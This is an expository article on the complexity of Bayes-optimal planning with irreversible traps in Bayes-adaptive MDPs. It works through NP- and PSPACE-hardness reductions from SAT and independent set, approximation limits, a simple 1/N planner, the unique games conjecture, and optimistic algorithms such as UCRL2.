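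When Kosoy asked the question, the known results for stochastic hypotheses ruled out only exact planners. For deterministic hypotheses, where every action has one certain outcome under each hypothesis, Kosoy knew of no hardness result and would not have been very surprised by either answer. An answer later posted on Theoretical Computer Science Stack Exchange more or less settled the matter, in Kosoy's view. Kosoy reports that planning is NP-hard even with deterministic hypotheses, and remains NP-hard when the planner is allowed an additive error of order $1/N$.

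*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* repeats the conclusion and adds that it holds for "a small number" of deterministic hypotheses. "Small" must mean polynomial in the size of the problem, not a fixed number such as ten. With deterministic hypotheses, the agent's belief depends only on which hypotheses it has ruled out, so a planner can fill in a table with one row for each pairing of a state with a set of surviving hypotheses. This table is manageable for ten hypotheses, which have only 1,023 non-empty subsets, but not for a hundred, which have about $10^{30}$.

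### One hypothesis for each clause

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) contains a construction that shows where the hardness comes from. The paper uses it for an agent that has no prior and must succeed in every environment on a list. Adding a uniform prior turns the construction into a proof about Bayes-optimal planning.

Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, in which the agent sets every variable, and build a planning problem from it:

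1. Each clause becomes one hypothesis, so $N=m$, and each has prior probability $1/m$.
2. The visible state shows which variable comes next. The agent's action sets it to true or false.
3. Under hypothesis $i$, a value that satisfies clause $i$ takes the agent straight to a good sink, with reward 1 at every step. Any other value takes it to the next variable.
4. If the last variable goes by without satisfying clause $i$, the agent lands in a bad sink with reward 0.

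Each hypothesis is deterministic and has only $n+2$ states. An agent that knows the clause can easily make one of its literals true, so the hindsight value tends to 1 for every formula. The trap is a wrong value for the last variable in the hidden clause, after which the agent can no longer reach the good sink.

What can the agent do when it doesn't know the clause? It has a choice to make only while it is still walking through the variables, and there is only one way to be at the fifth variable: the first four values all failed to satisfy the hidden clause. So a policy amounts to a fixed list of values, one for each variable. (Randomising only averages over such lists.) The agent ends in the good sink exactly when its list satisfies the hidden clause, which gives

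$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}V^{\text{Bayes}}=\max_{\text{assignments}}\ \frac{\text{number of clauses satisfied}}{m}.$$

The right-hand side is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most $1-1/m$ if it isn't. Deciding which case holds is NP-hard, so computing the Bayes-optimal value is NP-hard too.

The same argument covers planners that make small errors. Suppose the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at least $4nm$. A satisfying assignment reaches the good sink within $n$ steps, so its value is at least $1-1/(4m)$. A planner with an additive error of at most $1/(2m)$ then earns at least $1-3/(4m)$. This is more than it could earn with an assignment that misses a clause, so its actions must encode a satisfying assignment. This error bound is of order $1/N$, the same order that Kosoy reports.

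For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, the planning problem has 52 states, two actions and 200 hypotheses, or 20,800 table entries. A horizon of 40,000 steps is long enough for the argument. The formula has about $10^{15}$ possible assignments, and unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the right one in polynomial time for every formula. Planning with traps is therefore not feasible even in the weak sense, at least for errors this small.

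The proof rules out planners that do well when the horizon is polynomial in the size of the problem. This limit on the horizon matters because a planner whose running time could grow in proportion to the horizon, and whose loss only had to vanish eventually, could try every assignment once the horizon exceeded $2^n$.

The proof still works when the agent can see the state. In the POMDP version, the hidden state records whether the clause has been satisfied, and the agent finds out only at the end. Here the agent finds out immediately, but once the clause is satisfied, it has no decisions left to make. Until then, it learns that the hidden clause is not one of those it has already satisfied, and those clauses no longer matter to its remaining choices.

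### Four clauses on two variables

The smallest interesting case has two variables and all four clauses that contain both: $(x\lor y)$, $(x\lor\lnot y)$, $(\lnot x\lor y)$ and $(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)$. Every assignment satisfies exactly three of them.

Suppose the agent sets $x$ to true. With probability 1/2 the hidden clause is one of the first two, and the agent goes straight to the good sink. Otherwise it arrives at $y$ with an even belief over the last two clauses. One of them needs $y$ to be true and the other needs it to be false, so this is the two-sink example again, and the agent is right half the time. Its total chance of success is

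$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

Starting with $x$ false gives the same result. In the long-horizon limit the Bayes-optimal value is 3/4, the hindsight value is 1, and the best possible regret is 1/4.

If the formula is satisfiable, the best possible regret tends to zero instead, because one assignment works under every hypothesis and the agent never has to find out which clause was hidden. Deciding whether any policy has vanishing regret under a given prior is therefore NP-hard. With traps, an agent may be unable to tell in reasonable time whether it falls short of the hindsight value because of ignorance or bad planning.

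Every clause in the example has two literals, so a fast algorithm can decide whether all the clauses can hold together. Finding the largest number that can hold together is still NP-hard. For these problems, it is therefore easy to tell whether the Bayes-optimal value is 1, but hard to compute the value when it is lower.

### Deterministic hypotheses have short plans

Planning with deterministic hypotheses is NP-complete. It is a special case of planning in a deterministic POMDP, and it is again in NP because a good plan is short.

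One of van der Vegt and colleagues' test problems is a simplified version of the board game Mastermind. The agent guesses a code of coloured balls and learns after each guess how many balls were exactly right. A wrong last guess leads to a failure state. Each possible code is one deterministic hypothesis, so under a fixed strategy each code leads to one game, and 81 codes lead to at most 81 different games.

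In general, a policy that doesn't randomise produces one path for each hypothesis. The $N$ paths separate only when the hypotheses disagree about the next state, so they form a tree with at most $N$ leaves. Over $H$ steps, the policy needs at most $N\times H$ entries, and a computer can check its expected reward in polynomial time when $H$ is polynomial in the input size.

An unlimited horizon doesn't change this for discounted rewards. The agent needs to know only the current state and the set of surviving hypotheses. If both repeat, the path loops forever, and a formula gives the loop's discounted reward. As the paths separate, at most $2N-1$ different sets can occur, so with $|S|$ states the plan has at most $(2N-1)|S|$ entries. For 20 hypotheses and 100 states, that is 3,900 entries, while a table covering every state and every possible set would have about 105 million. The hard part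 is working out which few thousand of those 105 million entries a good policy will use.

### When chance sets some of the variables

Random transitions extend this construction to formulas that also have "for all" variables. In the state for such a variable, the agent moves to a state marked "true" or one marked "false" with probability 1/2 each, under every hypothesis. From there, it goes to the good sink if that value satisfies the hidden clause and to the next variable if it doesn't. van der Vegt and colleagues use this version to prove that their problem is PSPACE-hard.

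The example is the formula from the previous section, "for all $x$ there exists $y$" with the clauses $(x\lor y)$ and $(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)$. There are two hypotheses. If the coin makes $x$ true, the first clause holds, so an agent that is still walking knows that the hidden clause is the second one and sets $y$ to false. If the coin makes $x$ false, it sets $y$ to true. The agent always succeeds, so the value tends to 1.

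In the opposite order, "there exists $y$ such that for all $x$", the agent has to choose $y$ first. If it sets $y$ to true, it succeeds at once when the first clause is the hidden one. Otherwise, it falls into the bad sink if the coin makes $x$ true, which happens half the time. Its chance of success is therefore 3/4, and setting $y$ to false does no better.

For a general formula, the argument runs as in the POMDP proof. If the formula is true, the long-horizon value is 1. If it is false and the game involves $r$ coin flips, the value is at most

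$$1-\frac{2^{-r}}{m}.$$

Deciding whether the value is exactly 1 also decides whether the formula is true, so the problem is PSPACE-hard. For finite horizons it is also in PSPACE, as is planning in any POMDP. Exact finite-horizon planning is therefore PSPACE-complete even when the hidden part never changes and the agent observes everything else, which is the same worst-case complexity as for general POMDPs.

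Randomness makes the plan long because the limit of one path per hypothesis no longer applies. Even with only a hundred hypotheses, thirty visible coin flips can produce about a billion histories, and the agent may need a different response to each.

In Direction 7.2 of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether finding the Bayes-optimal policy, which is NP-hard, is also "NP-easy", meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve it if given instant answers to NP questions. With deterministic hypotheses, it is. The algorithm can find the best achievable value by asking whether some plan reaches various thresholds, and then fix the plan one entry at a time, checking after each that the best value is still achievable. With stochastic hypotheses, the problem is not NP-easy unless all of PSPACE is, which few complexity theorists expect.

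For many NP-hard optimisation problems, theorists have proved or conjectured the best approximation ratio that a fast algorithm can guarantee. Kosoy asked the question because he hoped for a similar result for Bayesian planning, which PSPACE-hardness would make seem "significantly less likely". However, the argument above establishes PSPACE-hardness only for exact planning, since the gap of $2^{-r}/m$ is very small. The next section discusses how much error makes the problem easier.

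### Is the best value equal to 1?

Researchers in formal verification have studied in detail a version of the problem in which the agent either achieves its objective or doesn't. They ask whether it can make success certain, or virtually certain. If the only reward is 1 per step in a good sink, the long-horizon limit of the Bayes-optimal value equals the highest probability of ever reaching that sink. The results therefore apply directly to planning with traps.

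Most of this work is about finding a policy that succeeds in every environment, without a prior. This differs from the Bayesian problem for values below 1, but Bordais and Raskin prove that the two coincide at value 1, provided the prior gives every hypothesis some weight. Suppose the least likely hypothesis has probability 1/100, and a policy succeeds with probability 0.9999 under the prior. If the policy failed more than 1% of the time under any one hypothesis, its average success probability would be below 0.9999. So as the average tends to 1, the success probability under every hypothesis must also tend to 1, whatever the exact positive weights in the prior.

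"Value 1" can mean that the player can win with probability 1, or only that the player can get arbitrarily close to it. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with playing cards. Someone removes one card from a standard deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and then has one chance to name the missing card. A player who waits until all 51 remaining cards have turned up, which takes about 230 draws on average, wins with probability 1. If someone adds a duplicate card instead, the player can only get arbitrarily close to probability 1, as in the three-card game earlier.

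The second kind of success requires the agent to dismiss a hypothesis that it has not strictly ruled out. In another of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples, an action is harmless in both of two possible environments, but repeating it eventually succeeds only in the first. An agent that has tried it many times without success can act as if it were in the second environment, with a small risk of being wrong. With many environments, the hard part is finding an order in which to discard them.

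Chatterjee and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. Deciding whether it can succeed with probability exactly 1 is also PSPACE-complete, which van der Vegt and colleagues had shown earlier for the case where success means reaching a goal. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed.

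These algorithms deal with infinite runs. Chatterjee and colleagues also allow more general objectives than reaching a goal, such as visiting some state infinitely often. The problem is hard even at finite horizons, because the clause construction never returns to a variable and ends after at most two steps per variable. The polynomial-time result for a fixed number of environments also holds at finite horizons. Success within $H$ steps is certain only if no possible run fails, so we can check it with a table indexed by state, surviving set and step number.

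Over infinite runs, the problem is easier when the hidden part is fixed. The table compares the two models for an agent trying to reach a goal with no deadline.

| Question | General POMDP | Bayes-adaptive MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy reach the goal with probability exactly 1? | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
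| What is the best probability, to within $\varepsilon$? | Undecidable | Computable |

The first row gives the simplest example of why. In a general POMDP, the set of states the agent might be in can grow and shrink again, so a planner may have to keep track of exponentially many sets at once. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the set of surviving hypotheses can only shrink, at most $N-1$ times. The algorithm of van der Vegt and colleagues works through these sets recursively. For each set, it solves the part of the problem in which the agent has not yet ruled out any more hypotheses, and calls itself to solve what follows each possible discovery. The calls are never more than $N$ deep, and the algorithm can discard the details of a branch once it has the answer, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

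For the last row, Bordais and Raskin's algorithm relies on evidence from actions whose outcome probabilities differ between hypotheses. After the agent has taken enough of these actions, its belief in at least one hypothesis has very probably fallen close to zero, and the algorithm drops that hypothesis. This barely changes the best value, since moving a probability of 0.001 from one hypothesis to another changes it by at most 0.001. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single hypothesis, and the problem is then an ordinary MDP.

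The memory this takes depends on how the probabilities are written in the input. If their length grows in proportion to the size of the numbers in them, polynomial memory is enough. In ordinary notation, the bound that Bordais and Raskin prove is exponential. For example, two hypotheses might give an outcome probabilities of $1/2$ and $1/2+2^{-50}$, which are short to write but take an enormous number of trials to tell apart.

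### Large memory and practical cases

A policy that is certain to succeed may need a lot of memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove this with a family of problems that have $2n$ environments and about $4n$ states. In each of $n$ rounds, the agent sees the letter a or b. One environment always produces a in that round, another always produces b, and the rest produce either letter with equal probability. Each letter therefore rules out exactly one environment. After $n$ rounds, $n$ environments remain, and the agent has exactly $n$ guesses to name the true one. It may need all $n$ guesses, so it has to remember exactly which environments remain.

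There are $2^n$ possibilities. For 40 environments, a controller written as a table needs at least 1,048,576 memory states. But that many states can be encoded in only 20 bits, and the rule fits in a sentence: guess each environment that the letters have not ruled out. The size of a policy's table therefore doesn't determine how hard the policy is to find or follow.

General-purpose software doesn't necessarily find such a rule. Van der Vegt and colleagues built a planner for these problems and gave it 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory. It failed on the problem in this family with 24 environments and 51 states, with every search order they tried.

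The same planner solved a much larger problem with a trap in it. An agent must cross a grid that contains one hole, and if it falls in, it can't get out. It doesn't know where the hole is, but it senses danger from one square away. The problem had 199 possible positions for the hole and 474 states. When the planner examined the smallest sets of surviving environments first, it took about six seconds to find a policy that is certain to cross safely. When it started with the largest sets, it ran out of memory.

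## How close to Bayes-optimal can a fast planner be guaranteed to get?

If finding the Bayes-optimal policy takes too long, a planner might still guarantee a fixed fraction of that policy's value. According to Kosoy, a good solution would guarantee some expected reward relative to the Bayes-optimal value, with a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more. It would also approach the Bayes-optimal value with near-optimal regret when there are no traps, and lose only a proportionately small amount when the traps are small.

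When the $N$ hypotheses are listed explicitly and rewards are never negative, a very simple, fast planner can guarantee roughly $1/N$ of the Bayes-optimal value. Unless P = NP, no fast planner can guarantee much more. Both results follow from short arguments, given known theorems about formulas and graphs.

### From seven eighths to any constant

In the clause construction, each hypothesis corresponds to one hidden clause of a formula, and the long-horizon Bayes-optimal value is the largest share of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. A planner with a good approximation ratio would therefore be a good approximation algorithm for MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many three-literal clauses as possible.

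Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, cite an early result that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of 112/113 for that problem unless P = NP. Johan Håstad later lowered the limit to 7/8 by proving that, for every $\delta>0$, it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8+\delta$ of the clauses.

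A planner can reach 7/8 here. If it sets every variable by a coin flip, a clause on three different variables fails only when all three literals are false, which has probability 1/8. The planner can achieve the same guarantee without randomness by choosing, for each variable in turn, the value that gives the better chance of success if coin flips set all the later ones. This choice is easy to compute, and the chance of success never drops below 7/8 along the way. The best guarantee for this family of problems is therefore known almost exactly.

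Other families are worse, because they can require the agent to succeed several times in a row. Suppose a hypothesis is now a list of $t$ clauses, one for each of $t$ rounds, and all $N=m^t$ lists are equally likely. In round $j$ the agent sets all the variables again. A value that satisfies the $j$-th clause takes it to the start of the next round, or to the good sink after the last round. If it sets all the variables without satisfying that clause, it goes to the bad sink.

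The clauses in different rounds are independent, so nothing the agent sees in one round helps it in the next. If the best assignment satisfies a share $v$ of the clauses, the agent passes each round with probability at most $v$, whatever happened before. It can reach that probability every time by repeating the best assignment, so

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}V^{\text{Bayes}}=v^t.$$

For a satisfiable formula this is 1. In the other case it is at most $(7/8+\delta)^t$, or about 0.26 for ten rounds. (Starting from 112/113, the same drop would take 150 rounds.)

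If a polynomial-time planner guaranteed a ratio $\rho$, say 1/100, we could use it to test whether the formula is satisfiable. We would choose $t$ large enough that $(7/8+\delta)^t$ is below $\rho$, and a horizon long enough that the delay hardly matters. We would then run the planner's policy against each of the $m^t$ hypotheses and average the results. The average would reach $\rho$, up to a negligible loss from delay, only if the formula is satisfiable, so P would equal NP. A planner that uses random numbers would instead give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which few complexity theorists expect either.

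The best value in the satisfiable case is 1, so this argument also applies to additive errors. No fast planner can guarantee a value within 0.7 of the Bayes-optimal value, or within any other fixed distance below 1. This is a much stronger result than the one about errors of order $1/N$.

The rounds resemble the chain of $m^2$ games that Lusena and colleagues built for POMDPs. Each of their games could draw a new clause, but a Bayes-adaptive MDP has only one draw, so the list of hypotheses has to cover every combination of clauses. The length of the list is polynomial for any fixed number of rounds $t$ and exponential for $t=m^2$. With 200 clauses, two rounds need 40,000 hypotheses and lower the limit to about 0.77, while ten rounds need about $10^{23}$ hypotheses. The theorem about constant ratios concerns growth rates, and it doesn't mean that a list of a few hundred hypotheses can make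 planning this hard to approximate.

The same limit applies to an agent that has no prior and maximizes its result in the worst environment. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can succeed in every environment. Otherwise, its worst result cannot be better than its average. Bovy and colleagues list the exact worst-case problem for multi-environment MDPs as PSPACE-complete for finite horizons, and the rounds show that approximating it within a constant factor is also hard.

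In active search, a planner has a fixed number of tests to find as many items of a rare type as possible, and it cannot recover a wasted test. According to *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021), Jiang and colleagues proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time policy guarantees any constant fraction of the optimal result. Their proof uses problems with "hidden treasures" that take exponential work to uncover. Adding a second source of perfectly accurate tests does not change this unless it allows exponentially many of them. The prior in active search usually comes from a statistical model instead of an explicit list, so this theorem alone would not rule out a planner that is feasible in the weak sense.

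### Random transitions

The earlier proof of PSPACE-hardness for stochastic hypotheses worked only for exact planning, because each coin flip halved the gap between the two cases. Condon and colleagues showed how to keep the gap constant.

Condon and colleagues study a version of the game between a player and fair coins in which the player tries to maximise the expected number of satisfied clauses. They prove that, for some constant below 1, approximating the maximum to within that ratio is PSPACE-hard. In the hard instances, either the player can satisfy every clause with certainty, or no strategy satisfies more than a fixed share of them on average.

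The proof turns any PSPACE question into a debate. One debater argues that the answer is yes, and the other makes random moves. Afterward, a verifier flips a few coins to decide where to look in the transcript and reads only a constant number of bits. A good debater always convinces the verifier if the answer is yes, but even the best debater succeeds with probability at most 1/3 if it is no.

The formula contains one block of $s$ clauses for each way the verifier's coins can land, and a block holds when the verifier would accept. There are only polynomially many blocks because the number of coin flips is logarithmic. If the answer is no, then on average at least 2/3 of the blocks contain an unsatisfied clause, so on average at least a fraction $2/(3s)$ of all clauses fails. The gap doesn't shrink as questions get longer because $s$ doesn't depend on their length.

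This exactly fits the clause construction with coins. The hidden clause is equally likely to be any of the $m$ clauses, so the agent's chance of reaching the good sink equals the expected share of clauses that its strategy satisfies. As before, adding rounds raises that share to the power $t$. Estimating the Bayes-optimal value to within any constant ratio is therefore PSPACE-hard when hypotheses are stochastic. A fast planner guaranteed to earn a constant fraction of the Bayes-optimal value would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, because one could estimate what it earns by simulating it many times.

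Condon and colleagues also apply their method to solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles and some tiles lie hidden under others. Each possible arrangement of the hidden tiles is a deterministic hypothesis that stays fixed throughout the game, and the player cannot put back a pair that turns out to be the wrong one to take. For arbitrarily large sets of tiles, approximating the best chance of winning is PSPACE-hard even to within a ratio of $n^{-c}$, where $n$ measures the size of the arrangement and $c$ is some constant below 1.

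Planning with deterministic hypotheses was only NP-complete in the previous section, but that result assumed the hypotheses were listed explicitly. Mah-Jongg has exponentially many possible tile arrangements, so a plan with one path for each arrangement would be exponentially large.

### One hypothesis for each vertex

A different construction gives a far worse ratio than any constant, and it needs only one hypothesis for each vertex of a graph. Take a graph with $N$ vertices and give each vertex $v$ a hypothesis with prior probability $1/N$. The agent goes through the vertices in a fixed order and decides whether to mark each one. Under hypothesis $v$:

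1. If the agent leaves $v$ unmarked, it falls into a bad sink with reward 0.
2. If it marks a neighbour of $v$, it falls into the bad sink as well.
3. Its decisions about all other vertices make no difference.
4. If it gets past the last vertex, it reaches a good sink with reward 1 at every step.

The agent has decisions to make only while it is still alive, so a policy that doesn't randomise is simply a set of marked vertices. Hypothesis $v$ ends well when $v$ is in the set and none of its neighbours are. The vertices for which this holds form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours. Conversely, the agent can mark any independent set it likes, and every vertex in it then ends well. In the long-horizon limit,

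$$V^{\text{Bayes}}=\frac{\text{size of the largest independent set}}{N}.$$

In a ring of five vertices, the largest independent set has two vertices and the Bayes-optimal value is 0.4. Marking a single vertex gives 0.2, and marking all five gives 0. An agent that knew the true vertex would mark only that one and always succeed, so the hindsight value is 1 for every graph.

Each time the agent leaves a vertex unmarked and survives, it can rule that vertex out. This doesn't help with its remaining choices, because the agent had already given up on that hypothesis when it made its plan.

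Large independent sets are hard to find. Håstad showed this in the 1990s under an assumption about randomised algorithms, and David Zuckerman later proved it assuming only that P and NP differ. For every $\varepsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with an independent set of at least $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ vertices from graphs in which none has more than $N^{\varepsilon}$. Therefore, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a ratio of $N^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$ unless P = NP.

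To get a sense of scale, take a million vertices and $\varepsilon=0.1$. In one kind of graph about 251,000 vertices are independent, and the Bayes-optimal value is 0.25. In the other kind it is at most four in a million. (The theorem concerns large $N$ and gives no guarantee about a million in particular.)

The best value here, $N^{-\varepsilon}$, shrinks slowly as the graph grows. The best value in the clause rounds stays at 1, but they rule out only constant approximation ratios.

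Neither one needs any loops before the final sinks. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) already notes that reaching a goal in several environments is NP-hard even when the environments are acyclic and the targets are sinks. It contrasts this with reaching several target sinks, each with its own required probability, in a single known MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time. In the graph problem, marking a vertex saves the agent under one hypothesis and ruins it under others, and these conflicts can match the edges of any graph.

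### A planner that guarantees 1/N

A planner can at least commit to a single hypothesis. It first computes the optimal value $V_i^*$ for each hypothesis $i$, which is fast because each hypothesis is an ordinary MDP. It then always follows the optimal policy for the hypothesis with the largest $b(i)V_i^*$, ignoring any evidence about which hypothesis is true.

This earns at least $b(i)V_i^*$, because rewards are never negative and the other hypotheses can only add to the total. The Bayes-optimal value is never above the hindsight value, and a sum of $N$ terms is at most $N$ times its largest term:

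$$V^{\text{Bayes}}\le\sum_{i=1}^N b(i)V_i^*\le N\max_i b(i)V_i^*.$$

The ratio is therefore at least $1/N$. The gap between this and the limit of $N^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$ is smaller than any fixed power of $N$.

The planner can earn as little as $1/N$ of the Bayes-optimal value. In a graph with no edges, the Bayes-optimal policy marks every vertex and earns 1, but a policy that is optimal for one vertex may mark only that vertex and earn $1/N$.

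Betting on a group of hypotheses is somewhat better. Split the list into groups of $k$ and, for each group, find the policy that earns the most from its members, counting the rest as zero. Write $W_g$ for what the best policy for group $g$ earns. The Bayes-optimal policy cannot earn more than $W_g$ from that group, so

$$V^{\text{Bayes}}\le\sum_g W_g\le\Big\lceil\frac Nk\Big\rceil\max_g W_g.$$

Following the policy for the best group thus guarantees a ratio of about $k/N$. With deterministic hypotheses, the planner can solve each small group with a table of states and surviving sets. For 1,000 hypotheses, groups of ten raise the guaranteed share from 0.1% to 1%. Groups of twenty would double the share, but each table would cover more than a million sets. In general $k$ can grow like $\log N$ before the running time stops being polynomial. (For stochastic hypotheses, a planner can solve small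 groups approximately by discretising beliefs.)

For an explicit list of hypotheses, the same inequality limits how bad the ratios can get, because the largest $b(i)V_i^*$ is easy to compute and always lies within a factor of $N$ of the Bayes-optimal value. This rules out a result as strong as that of Condon and colleagues, who show that the best probability of satisfying *all* the clauses at once, when coins set some of the variables, is PSPACE-hard to approximate even to within an exponentially small ratio.

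The $1/N$ guarantee holds for stochastic hypotheses too, so the upper and lower bounds nearly match whether the exact problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete. This also answers part of the worry in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that PSPACE-hardness would make optimal approximation results unlikely.

A planner that permanently commits to one hypothesis fails Kosoy's requirements for problems with no traps or only small ones. But the planner has the prior, so it can test an alternative in simulation before acting. Posterior sampling is a natural choice because it approaches the Bayes-optimal value when there are no traps. The planner draws hypotheses from the prior, simulates posterior sampling on each, and uses it in the real environment only if it clearly earns more than committing to one hypothesis. This takes time polynomial in the horizon and the desired accuracy.

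The combined planner keeps the $1/N$ guarantee, except for a small chance that a simulation is misleading, and it does well when there are no traps. If posterior sampling loses only 0.01 to traps, the combined planner loses about the same amount, plus the sampling error. Many small traps can still add up to a large loss, so this guarantee is weaker than one where the loss is proportional to the size of each trap.

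A fast planner can come close to meeting all the requirements in theory, but with 1,000 hypotheses, a guarantee of 0.1% of the best value is of little use. The upper and lower bounds are close together because the upper bound is so low, and a better guarantee requires assumptions about the problem.

### Measuring the gain over a safe policy

Adding a constant to every reward can improve the ratio of a policy's value to the best possible value without making the problem any easier. For example, if you add 1 to every reward, values that used to lie between 0 and 1 now lie between 1 and 2, so every policy earns at least half of the best possible value.

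*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests a measure without this defect. Fix a baseline policy $\pi_0$ that chooses its action from the current state alone, and compare gains over it:

$$\frac{V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_0}}{V^{\text{Bayes}}-V^{\pi_0}}.$$

A policy scores 1 if it is Bayes-optimal and 0 if it only matches the baseline. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the score. It seems reasonable to ask that a planner that already has a safe way to behave capture some share of the available improvement, even a small one.

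Unless P = NP, no deterministic fast planner can guarantee any positive share. The proof adds a safe exit to the original clause construction for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. At the start, the agent may play the game or leave for a sink that gives a reward of $1-1/(2m)$ at every step. The baseline always leaves. As before, the horizon is at least $4nm$.

If the formula is satisfiable, playing a satisfying assignment earns at least $1-1/(4m)$, which is more than the exit is worth. An assignment that leaves any clause unsatisfied earns at most $1-1/m$, which is less than the exit is worth. With 200 clauses, the exit is worth 0.9975, a satisfying assignment at least 0.99875, and any other assignment at most 0.995. A planner can therefore beat the baseline only by finding a satisfying assignment.

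A planner that guaranteed any positive share of the gain would have to find a gain whenever one exists, so even a guarantee of one part in $2^N$ would be enough to solve every problem in NP.

In this example, very little is at stake because the exit already earns almost everything. More is at stake in the version with ten rounds, where the best value is close to 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most about 0.26 if it isn't. If the exit is worth 0.3, any policy that earns more than that shows that the formula is satisfiable. A deterministic fast planner therefore cannot guarantee any improvement on 0.3, even in problems where the Bayes-optimal policy earns nearly 1.

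This conclusion does not strictly hold for randomised planners, which can secure a tiny positive share of the gain on average. Such a planner can guess an assignment, check it against the formula before acting, and play it if it satisfies every clause or take the exit if it doesn't. It never does worse than the baseline, and it finds a satisfying assignment, if one exists, with probability at least $2^{-n}$. Fast planners cannot secure a much larger share. A planner that secured even 1% of the gain on average would have to produce a satisfying assignment at least one time in a hundred, so a few hundred attempts would almost certainly find one.

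Lusena and colleagues' work on POMDPs shows the underlying difficulty. When rewards may be negative, a policy worth zero or less does not approximate one with positive value, so any planner with an approximation guarantee must determine exactly whether a positive value is possible. Subtracting a baseline creates this situation. With non-negative rewards, the planner can easily tell whether the best value is above zero by checking whether the agent can reach a reward. The simple $1/N$ planner can rely on this check, but a planner judged by its gain over a baseline cannot.

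### Does the unique games conjecture have a role?

The optimal ratio that Kosoy hoped for might have come from the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every variable takes one of a fixed number of colours. Each constraint links two variables, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each colour for one variable and following the links. But Khot conjectured that for any small $\delta$, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where a share $1-\delta$ of the constraints can hold from puzzles where at most a share $\delta$ can.

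For general priors, the theorems of Håstad and Zuckerman already lower the limit to nearly $1/N$ without assuming the conjecture, so there is no constant for the conjecture to determine.

It does matter for narrower families. One-round problems with two-literal clauses follow the same pattern as the colouring puzzles, and only a Bayes-optimal value of 1 is easy to recognise in them. If the unique games conjecture is true, the best ratio a fast planner can guarantee for this family is about 0.94.

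Kosoy has also suggested a more specific approach, in which the agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible, and explores to find more safe actions. With some priors the agent gets stuck, because no action is safe under all the hypotheses. One could then keep only a set of hypotheses on which the method works, chosen to have as much prior probability as possible. Kosoy speculates that, if the conjecture is true, finding the set with the most prior probability might be infeasible, but a sum-of-squares algorithm, which solves a sequence of convex relaxations, could get as close to that maximum as any fast method can.

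In the graph problem, when the agent reaches vertex $v$, hypothesis $v$ requires it to mark the vertex, and every neighbour's hypothesis requires it not to. If the set contains two neighbours, the agent has no safe choice at whichever it reaches first, because it cannot yet tell the two hypotheses apart. Otherwise, it always has a safe choice. The largest workable set is therefore the largest independent set, and finding an independent set even a tiny fraction of that size is NP-hard. So no fast planner can guarantee a good approximation for all priors unless P = NP.

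A fast planner can get within a factor of two of the optimum if we measure how much probability the agent *drops*. Suppose the largest workable set has probability 0.95, so the best solution drops 0.05. The planner can start with all the vertices and repeatedly remove pairs of neighbours until no two neighbours remain. The best solution must drop at least one vertex from each of these pairs, so the planner drops at most twice as much, or 0.10. It earns at least 0.90 by marking exactly the vertices it keeps, compared with the Bayes-optimal value of 0.95.

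Khot and Oded Regev proved that, if the unique games conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that the probability it drops is within a constant factor smaller than two of the minimum. A factor of two is useful only when the conflicts between hypotheses involve little of the prior. If the agent has to drop half of the probability even in the best case, the guarantee allows it to drop all of it.

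## Is irreversibility itself the cause of the hardness?

In the long-horizon hardness proofs for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, a wrong choice sends the agent to a sink, a bad state it can't leave. The agent also doesn't know which hypothesis is true and gets only one attempt. To find out what the sink contributes to the hardness, we can remove it, keep everything else the same, and see whether a fast planner now does well.

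### What fast algorithms achieve without traps

If every hypothesis is communicating, there are polynomial-time algorithms that come as close as we like to the Bayes-optimal value once the horizon is long enough. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one of the best known, UCRL2. It repeats three steps:

1. From what has followed each action in each state so far, work out a range of plausible transition probabilities and rewards.
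2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any MDP within those ranges.
3. Follow that policy until the agent has taken some action in some state twice as often as before, then go back to step 1.

Although infinitely many MDPs fit the ranges, the algorithm can carry out step 2 with the usual method for a known MDP. As Boone and Zhang (2024) explain in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, it treats the choice of probabilities as part of the action. In each state, it picks an action together with the most favourable probabilities allowed for it, and the usual method finds the best combination.

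This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The true MDP almost certainly lies within the ranges, so the optimistic prediction is at least as high as the best achievable reward. If the policy's actual reward matches the prediction, the policy is optimal. If the reward is lower, the agent must be taking actions whose effects it has misjudged, and the ranges shrink each time it takes them.

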